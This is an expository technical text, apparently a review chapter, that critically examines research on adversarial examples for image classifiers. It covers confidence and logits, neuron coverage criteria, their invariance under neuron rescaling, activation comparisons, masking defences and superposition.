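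Ozbulak and colleagues illustrated the lemma with a photograph of an arctic fox, which the image classifier ResNet-50 labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.99. It labelled three adversarial versions "radio", each with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. Confidence therefore did not reflect the fortyfold difference between the adversarial images' top logits, or how abnormal those logits were. A simple limit on the logits would have revealed the abnormality.

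According to the second lemma, confidence can fall while the top logit rises, if another class's logit rises by more. When only two classes have a noticeable probability, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits. Raising the logits from 10 and 8 to 20 and 19, for example, lowers confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. In the ImageNet illustration, ResNet-50 recognised an apple with a confidence of 0.95. Successive adversarial versions produced higher top logits but lower confidence, because almost all the probability was divided between two of the thousand classes.

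The lemma requires the remaining classes to have negligible probability, but its printed statement omits this condition. Suppose the logits for "coat", "shirt" and "bag" are 2, 0 and 1.9. If the logit for "coat" rises by 1 and the logit for "shirt" by 1.1, confidence in "coat" rises from 0.49 to 0.67, because "bag" loses more probability than "shirt" gains. The ImageNet examples meet the condition.

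When two classes dominate, the confidence in the top class is at least about 0.5. When m classes have nearly equal logits far above the rest, the confidence can be as low as about 1/m. An adversarial example with very high logits can therefore look weak if confidence is the only measure used.

Ozbulak and colleagues then tested whether confidence tracks transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. They took about 2,000 examples made for VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50. In one experiment, VGG-16's confidence reached 100% almost immediately and stayed there while the share of examples that fooled ResNet-50 grew. In the other, confidence stayed at about 60% while that share grew. The results were similar for other pairings of these two networks and a third, AlexNet.

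The test has two limitations. Ozbulak and colleagues removed examples that never transferred, so the results show how confidence relates to transfer only among examples that eventually transferred. They also set no limit on the size of the changes, although they expected that a limit would not affect the pattern in logits and confidence.

They concluded that logits are a better clue to an example's strength than confidence is, but warned that logits are not sufficient either. Their conclusion applies only within one network. Dividing all of ResNet-50's logits by 10 would reduce the top logit from 4,000 to 400 without changing any prediction, so raw logits are no better than confidence for comparing models.

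### High confidence far from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that replace negative totals with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that such a network can make predictions with almost full confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

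The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as every neuron stays in the same one of these two states, the whole network acts as a single linear formula plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one the logit of class k is

zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ,

where vₖ is a fixed list of weights for that region and aₖ a fixed number. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the path eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the class whose logit rises fastest pulls steadily ahead of the others.

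With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5α, confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. By the theorem, for almost every starting input, confidence reaches any given level below 1 at some value of α. The theorem requires that no region has identical weights for two classes, because the gap between their logits would then stay fixed. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever violate it. The theorem also covers convolutional layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative totals instead of setting them to zero.

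Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by T makes the gap grow more slowly, but a larger α still brings confidence as close to 1 as before. The cause is the shape of the network's function and not softmax alone, because Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance from the training points, give nearly equal softmax probabilities to all classes far from those points.

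The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues nevertheless tried the construction on images of random noise. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor by which they had to multiply an image to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. When they forced the multiplied images back into the valid pixel range, these networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them, for each of the four datasets tested.

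Training can greatly increase the multiplication needed to produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. On MNIST, the median multiplication rose to 3.0 × 10¹⁵, and when the images were forced back into the valid range, none exceeded 95% confidence. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 50.2% of the images forced back into range still exceeded 95%.

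Adversarial examples lie close to real images, so the theorem does not predict how confident a network will be on them. The noise training still affected that confidence, even though it used no adversarial examples made from real images. On SVHN, average confidence on attacked test images fell from 1.000 to 0.369, while the error rate on clean images barely changed, from 3.53% to 3.52%. This average does not measure how many attacked images the network misclassified, so it is not evidence of a matching gain in robustness.

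### Rescaling a neuron

The argument against threshold-based neuron coverage (NC) resembles the one about temperature, but it applies inside the network. For any positive number s, multiplying a ReLU's total by s multiplies its output by s. Take one hidden neuron and make two changes:

- multiply its incoming weights and its bias, a constant added to its total, by s
- divide all its outgoing weights by s.

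The neuron's activation is now s times as large on every input, but the next layer multiplies it by weights that are s times smaller, so that layer receives the same totals as before. The network's logits, predictions, confidence and robustness therefore don't change. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves this for networks without normalisation layers in which every connection has its own weight. Each hidden neuron can have a different s, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, so for every such network, infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

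These copies can have very different coverage. With a threshold above 0, NC falls to 0 if s is small enough for every neuron, and rises to the share of neurons that give a positive output on at least one input if s is large enough. Only a threshold of exactly 0, which *DeepXplore* used in some experiments, avoids this problem, because multiplying an output by a positive number doesn't change whether it is positive.

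Scaling outputs within each layer does not solve the problem, because it cancels s only if every neuron in the layer has the same s. In the earlier four-neuron example, rescaling only neurons 1 and 2 with s = 0.1 gives activations of 0.09, 0.01, 0.6 and 0 on the clean image, and 0.03, 0.08, 0.6 and 0 on the adversarial one.

| Measure, both images together | Original network | Rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
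| NC, threshold 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| NC with layer-wise scaling, threshold 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| KMNC, k = 4 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| NBC | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| SNAC | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The last three measures stay the same because Ma and colleagues defined them using each neuron's own training range. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's outputs and the boundaries between its sections by s, and changes its range from [lowₙ, highₙ] to [s × lowₙ, s × highₙ]. Each output within the range therefore stays in the same section, and an output above the maximum stays above it. The variants that widen the range by part of a standard deviation also stay the same, because the standard deviation is multiplied by s too. This assumes that the tester measures the range again on the rescaled network. TKNC can change because it compares the raw outputs of different neurons.

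Rescaling also multiplies neuron sensitivity by s, because sensitivity measures the size of a change in the neuron's output. In the example, neuron 1's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.06, although its influence on the next layer is the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) similarly proves that rescaling multiplies the variance of a neuron's output by s². Choosing s separately for each neuron can therefore put neurons with non-zero variance in any order. The paper's own measure avoids this by multiplying the variance by the squared size of the neuron's outgoing weights, so that s cancels. A similar correction would prevent rescaling from changing neuron sensitivity.

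In a convolutional layer, the argument works only if all the outputs of a channel have the same s, because they share one filter. It fails for neurons that feed directly into a normalisation layer that calculates its scale from each input. It also depends on the activation function. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the only activation functions in a widely used software library with the necessary property are ReLU, leaky ReLU and the identity, which leaves its input unchanged.

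Training also does not choose s at random, so real networks may differ much less than the algebra allows. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* shows that rescaling changes how fast the incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other, so two copies that compute the same function may diverge if training continues. The proof therefore shows that NC does not determine robustness, but not how often the two are mismatched among trained models.

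Rescaling a neuron does not change measures based on its own range, but adding neurons can. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to add neurons without changing a network's function. One is to add neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero, and the other is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. On the adversarial image in the example, only neuron 2 exceeds its training range, so SNAC is 1 of 4. Duplicating neuron 2 makes it 2 of 5. If 97 copies shared the original outgoing weights equally, SNAC would be 97 of 100 and the network would still give the same answers. A high SNAC therefore need not mean that a network is fragile, although such extreme networks are unlikely to arise by accident.

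### Adding inputs to a test set

Adding inputs to the test set can never lower NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC or TKNC. Each counts the neurons or activation ranges that at least one input reaches, as a fraction of a fixed total, and a new input cannot undo what earlier inputs reached. For KMNC, NBC and SNAC, this holds only if the tester keeps the training range fixed and does not widen it to include the new inputs.

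In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count a neuron as covered if its maximum output over the test set reaches the threshold. Adding inputs to the test set cannot lower that maximum, so NC cannot fall either.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that every coverage measure should have this property, called monotonicity, and criticise a newer measure, neural coverage (NLC), for lacking it. NLC uses the variances and covariances of neurons' outputs. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original inputs.

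NLC's developers suggested updating the score only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. For the inputs 5, −5, 10 and −10, the final score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, but 100 if 10 and −10 do. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that the order could lower NLC by up to 10.42%.

Monotonicity makes sense for a measure of how much testing someone has done, but it makes rises in coverage hard to interpret. Adding adversarial images to a clean test set can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged, whatever the images contain. A rise is evidence that adversarial images are special only if it is larger than the rise from adding the same number of new clean images. Ren and colleagues found that most of the gain from inputs that caused errors came from the inputs being new.

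The gain in coverage also depends on what the test set already contains. A new input raises coverage only by reaching items that no earlier input reached, so it can never add more to a test set than to a subset of it. In the four-neuron example, the adversarial image adds neuron 2 to the clean image's coverage, but it would add nothing if the test set already included another clean image that activated neuron 2.

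NC cannot rise further once every neuron is covered, and a few ordinary inputs can be enough to cover them all. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes that a handful of training inputs can achieve 100% NC. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%, and reports that two inputs were enough for LeNet-1 because most inputs activated all its neurons. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduced NLC, illustrates that the inputs need not be varied, with an example in which images of the digit 1 alone can fully cover a pair of neurons.

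How soon NC saturates depends on the network and the threshold. *DeepXplore* reports that, at a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs cover 17.3% to 19.8% of the neurons in three networks that detect malicious PDF files, and the full test set of 10,000 files covers 100%. Adding adversarial files to that test set therefore could not have changed NC, however many of them caused errors.

The range-based measures saturate less easily than NC. Full KMNC requires at least k inputs, and NBC and SNAC are zero for any test set drawn entirely from the training set, because those images determined the range. Unlike NC, NBC and SNAC can rise only when an input drives a neuron outside its training range, but an unusual clean image can do this too, not only an adversarial one.

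## Comparing a network's activity on clean and adversarial inputs

Comparing a network's activations on a clean image and its adversarial version shows which neurons the attack changed on that image, which coverage cannot show. Researchers record the activations in each layer for both images and subtract one set from the other. Averaging the differences over many pairs shows which neurons' activations the attack usually raises or lowers. Neuron sensitivity is also an average over pairs, but it ignores the direction of each change.

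The clean and adversarial inputs pass through the same weights, so rescaling is less of a problem here than in comparisons between networks. Multiplying a neuron's output by s multiplies both of its activations by s, so the percentage change between them stays the same.

Changes in activation are harder to interpret than to measure. Suppose a neuron's activation falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when an attack makes a network mistake a shirt for a coat. The fall may have helped cause the error, or it may be a by-product of changes in earlier layers and have no effect on the answer. The neuron may also react in much the same way to any disturbance, including random noise that leaves the answer unchanged. Finding a difference does not show which explanation is right. The network calculates its logits from its last hidden layer using fixed weights, so any attack that changes the answer must change activations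 in that layer.

### Where the two runs diverge

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each aimed at a class that the networks had considered very unlikely. For each neuron they studied, they compared the real images that activated it most with the adversarial images that activated it most. One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. In the adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds.

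The same shift appeared across whole layers. In the last convolutional layer, the average distance from an adversarial image to real images of the wrong class was 73% of the usual distance between the two classes for VGG-16, 80% for AlexNet and 76% for ResNet-18.

Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons do not really detect objects. Their results support this but are less informative about how the errors arise. These layers are close to the output, and the attack had already forced the network to answer "bird", so neurons that support that answer would have to be active whatever the attack had done in earlier layers.

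In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for comparing a network's activations on clean and adversarial inputs at every layer. In one case they compared 11 photographs of pandas with adversarial versions that ResNet-101 classified as guenon monkeys. The similarity between the two sets of activations stayed near 1 through the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and then declined to about 0. At the layer where it dropped sharply, the largest difference was in a channel that responds to black patches like a panda's ears. In later layers, channels that respond to a panda's face were also much less active on the adversarial images.

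Failing to detect the ears may have caused the network to miss the face, but this case study is only observational. Testing the explanation would require restoring the ear channel's original activation and checking whether the face channels recovered. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the most active neurons as the most important. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, one of the two most active channels responded to the ball, which was irrelevant to the network's prediction. They therefore chose neurons using both activations and gradients, which measure how much a small change in each neuron would affect the prediction.

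### Suppression and promotion

An attack can make a network prefer "coat" to "shirt" by lowering the score for "shirt", raising the score for "coat", or both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each part of an adversarial change contributes to these two effects. They divided the image into regions of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the change from one region at a time, and recorded what happened to the logits. If x′ is the adversarial image, δᵢ the part of the change in region i, and Z the logit of a class, then

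suppressionᵢ = Z_true(x′ − δᵢ) − Z_true(x′)

promotionᵢ = Z_wrong(x′) − Z_wrong(x′ − δᵢ)

rᵢ = log₂(promotionᵢ / suppressionᵢ).

A small positive number replaces any negative result, so the ratio is always defined. A region mainly promotes the wrong class if r is above 1, meaning that promotion is more than twice as large as suppression. It mainly suppresses the true class if r is below −1, and it counts as balanced if r is from −1 to 1.

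Suppose an adversarial image has logits of 1.5 for "shirt" and 2.5 for "coat", and removing the change from one region gives logits of 1.9 and 0.9. The change in that region suppresses "shirt" by 0.4 and promotes "coat" by 1.6, so r is 2 and the region mainly promotes "coat".

The label depends on how the network expresses its scores. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A second network that subtracted the "coat" logit from all its logits would therefore behave identically, but its "coat" logit would always be 0. In this second network, the same region would have a suppression of 2.0 and no promotion, so it would count as suppressing "shirt". Only the combined effect, which is 2.0 in both networks, describes the behaviour they share.

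Xu and colleagues examined 5,000 adversarial examples from four attacks on two ImageNet classifiers. Regions with larger changes generally had larger combined effects. This relationship was weakest for an iterative version of FGSM, which alters almost every pixel whether or not the pixel matters.

They then reran the attacks, changing only the regions that had produced most of the effect. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on a 101-layer ResNet, the number of altered pixel values fell from 268,117 to 21,103, yet the attack still succeeded every time and the overall size of the change rose only from 0.697 to 0.727. More than 90% of the original alterations were therefore unnecessary. Many of the activation changes they produced were probably unnecessary too, so a difference in activation between the clean and adversarial runs may not have helped cause the misclassification.

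These attacks targeted a wrong class chosen in advance, so their objective directly promoted that class. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) looked for the same pattern under PGD attacks that only had to make the network wrong. They first ranked neurons by their importance to each class, using two methods. One switches off a neuron and measures how far the class's logit falls. The other uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to find neurons whose activity matches the class's name.

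The figures below are average changes in activation for five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under 50-step PGD.

| Neurons important to | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The class predicted after the attack | +32.6% | (the true class) |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class in particular | −0.2% | −11.7% |

Failed attacks are a useful comparison because they use the same method and perturbation limit as successful attacks but don't cause an error. They lowered the activity of the true-class neurons more than successful attacks did, on average and in three of the five models. A large fall in that activity is therefore not enough to cause a misclassification.

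Kulkarni and Weng attribute an attack's success to a shift of activity towards the neurons of another class. The table fits this account, but it uses only the class the network went on to predict for successful attacks, and an average over the nine classes other than the true one for failed attacks. If one of those nine had risen by 33% and the other eight had fallen by 9%, the average would still be about −4%. A fairer comparison would use only the runner-up class in each failed attack.

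### Masking the neurons that change

Intervening on neurons gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing their recorded activity on paired clean and adversarial inputs. If certain neurons help produce the error, masking them (setting their outputs to zero) should prevent some errors, while masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons should not.

In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, Xu and colleagues masked ten units that were both highly sensitive to PGD and responsive to recognisable concepts. They then measured the network's accuracy on 1,000 attacked images.

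| | Ten sensitive units masked | Ten random units masked | No masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 60.1% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.5% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 39.7% | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 33.6% | 14.3% | 15.7% |

The random control shows that removing just any ten units would not help, so the sensitive units did carry part of the attack's effect. It is less certain how much robustness the masking adds, because accuracy was still falling at 100 steps and PGD was the only attack tested. Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

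Kulkarni and Weng used much stronger attacks. Their defence runs each image through the network twice. The first run predicts the class, and the second keeps only the penultimate-layer neurons most important to that class, usually 50 out of 512 or 640. If an attacker makes the first prediction wrong, the second run keeps the wrong neurons. To make the first prediction harder to manipulate, Kulkarni and Weng add a little random noise to the image before the first run.

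They tested the defence with AutoAttack and with a set of nine attacks, counting an image as robust only if all nine failed. Three of the nine targeted the defended network. The other six used adversarial examples made for the original network, which are likely to mislead the first guess. The results below are for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at the standard limit of 8/255.

| Neurons kept in the second run | Noise in the first run | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
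|---|---|---|---|
| All (no defence) | No | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| 50 at random | Yes | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 important, by switching off | No | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 important, by switching off | Yes | 59.61% | 57.88% |
| 50 important, by CLIP | No | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| 50 important, by CLIP | Yes | 60.26% | 57.46% |

Without noise, masking seemed to add two or three points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under the nine attacks. With noise, a gain of 1.3 to 1.8 points remained. Noise alone and random masking each added almost nothing, so the choice of neurons mattered. Average gains under the nine attacks ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

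This effect is small. The undefended network failed on 43.88% of the images under the nine attacks, and the better version of the defence corrected about one in 25 of those failures. The remaining gain also depends on a random component, which RobustBench does not allow. But Kulkarni and Weng included an attack that averages over the randomness, so the gain is less likely to come merely from noise hindering the attacks. Their results support a causal role for class-important neurons in some errors.

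### Gates in ordinary and adversarially trained networks

A ReLU acts as a gate that is open when its total input is positive. Recording only whether each gate is open avoids the rescaling problem, as does setting the coverage threshold to 0.

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied these gates in a network designed to make them easier to analyse. One part of the network determines which gates are open, and a second part uses the open gates to calculate the answer. The first part is entirely linear, so each gate corresponds to a flat boundary in the space of images and is open or closed depending on which side the image lies.

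On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, PGD flipped fewer gates in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. An attack flips a gate by moving the image across that gate's boundary, and images tended to lie farther from these boundaries in the adversarially trained networks, which partly explains the difference.

Rao and colleagues then measured how much the open gates for one digit overlapped with those for another. The averages below, calculated from their results for convolutional networks, cover all ten pairs of the digits 0 to 4.

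| Training | Overlap, clean images | Overlap, PGD images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7% | 81.2% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 76.5% | 79.7% | 78.9% |

The attack raised the overlap by 10.5 points in the ordinary network and by 3.2 points in the adversarially trained one. Rao and colleagues see the smaller increase as a key feature of adversarial training. But PGD fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image and the adversarially trained one on only about a fifth, so errors make up a much larger share of the ordinary network's average. If gates overlap more whenever a network confuses two digits, the ordinary network would show a larger increase for that reason alone. Comparing only the images on which the attack succeeded would distinguish between the two explanations.

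The overlap between classes on clean images was higher in the more robust network, so treating low overlap as a sign of robustness would be misleading.

Rao and colleagues also masked gates in fully connected networks, choosing them at random or by their typical distance from the images. Masking by distance substantially reduced accuracy under PGD in the adversarially trained networks, but it also reduced clean accuracy. The gates clearly matter to classification, but because both accuracies fell, the experiment does not isolate a separate contribution to robustness.

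### Random noise and the neuron cover change rate

All the activation comparisons so far have been between adversarial and clean images. None included images with random changes of equal size, which would show how much of the difference any disturbance of that size would cause.

A calculation for a single neuron indicates what to expect from such a control. In the earlier example, an attacker raised a neuron's total by 78.4m by shifting 784 pixels by 0.1 each, where m is the average size of the neuron's weights. If the shifts have random directions instead, most of them cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical change is 0.1 × √784 × m, or 2.8m. The attack therefore changes this neuron's total 28 times as much as random noise of the same size. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the ratio would be about 518.

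Equal-sized noise is therefore a weak control. Any input change targeted at particular neurons would change their activations much more than noise does, even if the network's answer stayed the same. Failed attacks are a stricter control because they are targeted too.

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, used random noise for a different purpose. They proposed the neuron cover change rate as a quick measure of robustness that needs no attack. Their definition is in words: add a random perturbation to an image and measure how much the outputs of the neurons change. They calculated the change with the ℓ2 norm, so a natural way to write it is

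NCCR(x) = ‖F(x + η) − F(x)‖₂,

where F(x) is the list of neuron outputs for image x and η is the noise. A low value is supposed to indicate a robust network.

Despite its name, the NCCR measures changes in neurons' outputs, not in neuron coverage. If an image gave four neurons outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and a noisy copy gave 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the NCCR would be √(0.6² + 0.7²), or about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, each image would activate two neurons, so coverage would not change. Pu and colleagues' introduction describes the NCCR as a difference in coverage, which would be 0 here, but their later definition and calculations use the outputs.

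To test whether NCCR reflects robustness, they compared one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks on each of two datasets.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Madry method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0% | 93.68% | 94.20% |
| MNIST, random noise | 85.32% | 93.75% | 97.70% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0% | 47.19% | 47.32% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 93.49% | 87.24% | 87.08% |

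The ordinary network had clearly the highest NCCR on both datasets, and the Madry network had a slightly lower value than the other adversarially trained network. This order matches accuracy under PGD, but it is weak evidence. The two adversarially trained networks differ by only 0.52 points on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, so the test effectively just compares ordinary with adversarial training on two datasets, and any measure that adversarial training lowers would pass it.

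NCCR also fails the rescaling test, because rescaling a hidden neuron changes its contribution to the score but not the network's predictions. Adversarial training could lower the score partly by making activations smaller. Another difficulty is that resistance to noise and resistance to attack can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 93.49% of noisy images correctly, more than either of the other networks, but it classified none of the attacked images correctly.

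Pu and colleagues also claim that NCCR measures the robustness of individual inputs. They argue that adversarial images lie near a boundary between classes and should therefore react more to noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images had higher values overall, but their values overlapped with those of clean images, and Pu and colleagues call the distance-based score "an unsuitable indicator" for modelling robustness. For detection, they instead trained a classifier on a whole vector of changes. Its success is evidence that the pattern of changes contains useful information, but it doesn't show that the single score measures robustness.

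Changing the noise level can even reverse which inputs have higher NCCR. In one test, a network had learned to give a fixed answer whenever an image contained a small white square. Images with the square had lower NCCR than clean images under weak noise, but higher NCCR under noise strong enough to destroy the whole picture. The definition of NCCR therefore needs to specify the noise level for a ranking of inputs to have a fixed meaning.

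### Neurons that respond to several unrelated features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so a label such as "the panda-ear channel" may describe only part of what a neuron responds to. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across those neurons. These patterns cannot all be independent, so activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses others, an effect researchers call interference.

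A network with two neurons and three classes shows how an attack can use interference. Suppose each unit of evidence for "shirt" raises neuron 1 by 1, and each unit of evidence for "coat" raises neuron 2 by 1. Because there is no third neuron, each unit of evidence for "bag" changes both, lowering neuron 1 by 0.6 and raising neuron 2 by 0.8. The network calculates each class's logit using these same amounts as weights, so the logit for "bag" is 0.8 times neuron 2 minus 0.6 times neuron 1.

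| | Clean input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for shirt, coat, bag | 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Neuron 1 (also the "shirt" logit) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Neuron 2 (also the "coat" logit) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "Bag" logit | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The altered input still contains more evidence for a shirt than for anything else, but the network classifies it as a coat. A paired comparison would show the "shirt" neuron's activation falling and the "coat" neuron's rising, the usual pattern of suppression and promotion. But the attacker only added evidence for a bag and left the evidence for shirts and coats unchanged. The two neurons did cause the error, but anyone relying on their usual labels would misidentify what the attacker changed.

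With three neurons, each feature could have its own, the logits would be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the network would still answer "shirt". Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran this kind of intervention in small trained networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Their inputs contained known amounts of evidence for each class, so they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct answer. PGD succeeded when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the two numbers were equal.

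Stevinson and colleagues also used the interference to predict how attacks would change the input. In a linear network, the best attack changes each input in proportion to its effect on the difference between the two classes' logits. In the two-neuron example, a unit of bag evidence moves that difference by 1.4, compared with 1 for a unit of coat evidence, so the bag is the better target. The cosine similarity between the predicted changes and those PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones.

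They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they used the output weights to predict its effect on classes other than the true one and the wrong one. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Interference between classes therefore accounts for much of an attack's structure only when the network is severely compressed. The compression also cut clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

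Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition alone does not determine robustness. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet-18, the larger network they studied, so they relied on indirect measures there.

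One of these measures comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoder can separate features that share neurons. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features for 100,000 images in each condition.

| ResNet-18 layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
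| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as the interference account predicts for an attack that exploits many features at once. FGSM barely changed that number, despite having a larger effect than PGD in the first layer, so not all attacks cause a large increase in late-layer features. The increase under PGD might also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more features to describe any unusual activity, whether or not that activity leads to an error. Comparing PGD with noise or failed attacks that disturbed the last stage equally would help test this, but Gorton and Lewis compared the attacks only with clean images.

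## Does coverage rise because inputs are adversarial?

The first support for coverage as a sign of errors came from comparing the coverage of an ordinary test set before and after adding adversarial versions of its inputs. Coverage usually rose. Researchers took this to mean that adversarial inputs put the network into states the ordinary tests had missed, so a test set with higher coverage is more likely to expose errors.

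### DeepGauge's enlarged test sets

Ma and colleagues ran this experiment when they introduced the DeepGauge criteria. They used three small digit classifiers (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) with the 10,000 MNIST test images, and two large networks (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) with 5,000 ImageNet images. Their four attacks were FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, the basic iterative method (BIM) and JSMA. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. JSMA changes the pixels that most raise the score of a chosen wrong class. The team could not get JSMA to run on the ImageNet networks.

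For each attack, they made one adversarial image per test image and added the whole batch to the original set.

| Coverage (%) | Test images only | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, KMNC (k = 10,000) | 39.7 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| LeNet-4, NBC | 9.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| LeNet-4, SNAC | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
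| LeNet-4, TKNC (k = 1) | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50, KMNC (k = 10,000) | 22.8 | 29.3 | 29.6 | – | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50, NBC | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.5 | – | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, SNAC | 4.7 | 7.0 | 13.1 | – | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50, TKNC (k = 1) | 26.8 | 30.3 | 29.1 | – | 29.5 |

Most of the criteria rose, and the two boundary criteria nearly tripled on ResNet-50 with BIM. (The paper gives the rise in NBC from 4.1% to 11.5% as 280%, but it is 180%.) NC barely changed at any of four thresholds. Ma and colleagues counted this against NC, because it could not distinguish the original test data from data that made the network fail. They attributed NC's insensitivity to applying one threshold to neurons with very different typical outputs and to rescaling each layer separately for every image.

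They concluded that raising coverage on their own criteria could somewhat improve a test set's ability to find faults, but warned that an increase in coverage does not necessarily mean the tests have found a new fault.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, JSMA images doubled SNAC on LeNet-4, but the same number of Carlini–Wagner images left it at 13.5%. Both attacks are meant to cause errors, so causing an error is evidently not enough to push new neurons above their training range. Ma and colleagues suggest that Carlini–Wagner makes smaller changes, which disturb the network less. If so, SNAC depended on how an image had changed, whether or not the change caused an error.

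### Twice as many inputs

Each enlarged set had twice as many images as the set it was compared with. Adding inputs can never lower these measures, so almost any extra images would have produced some rise.

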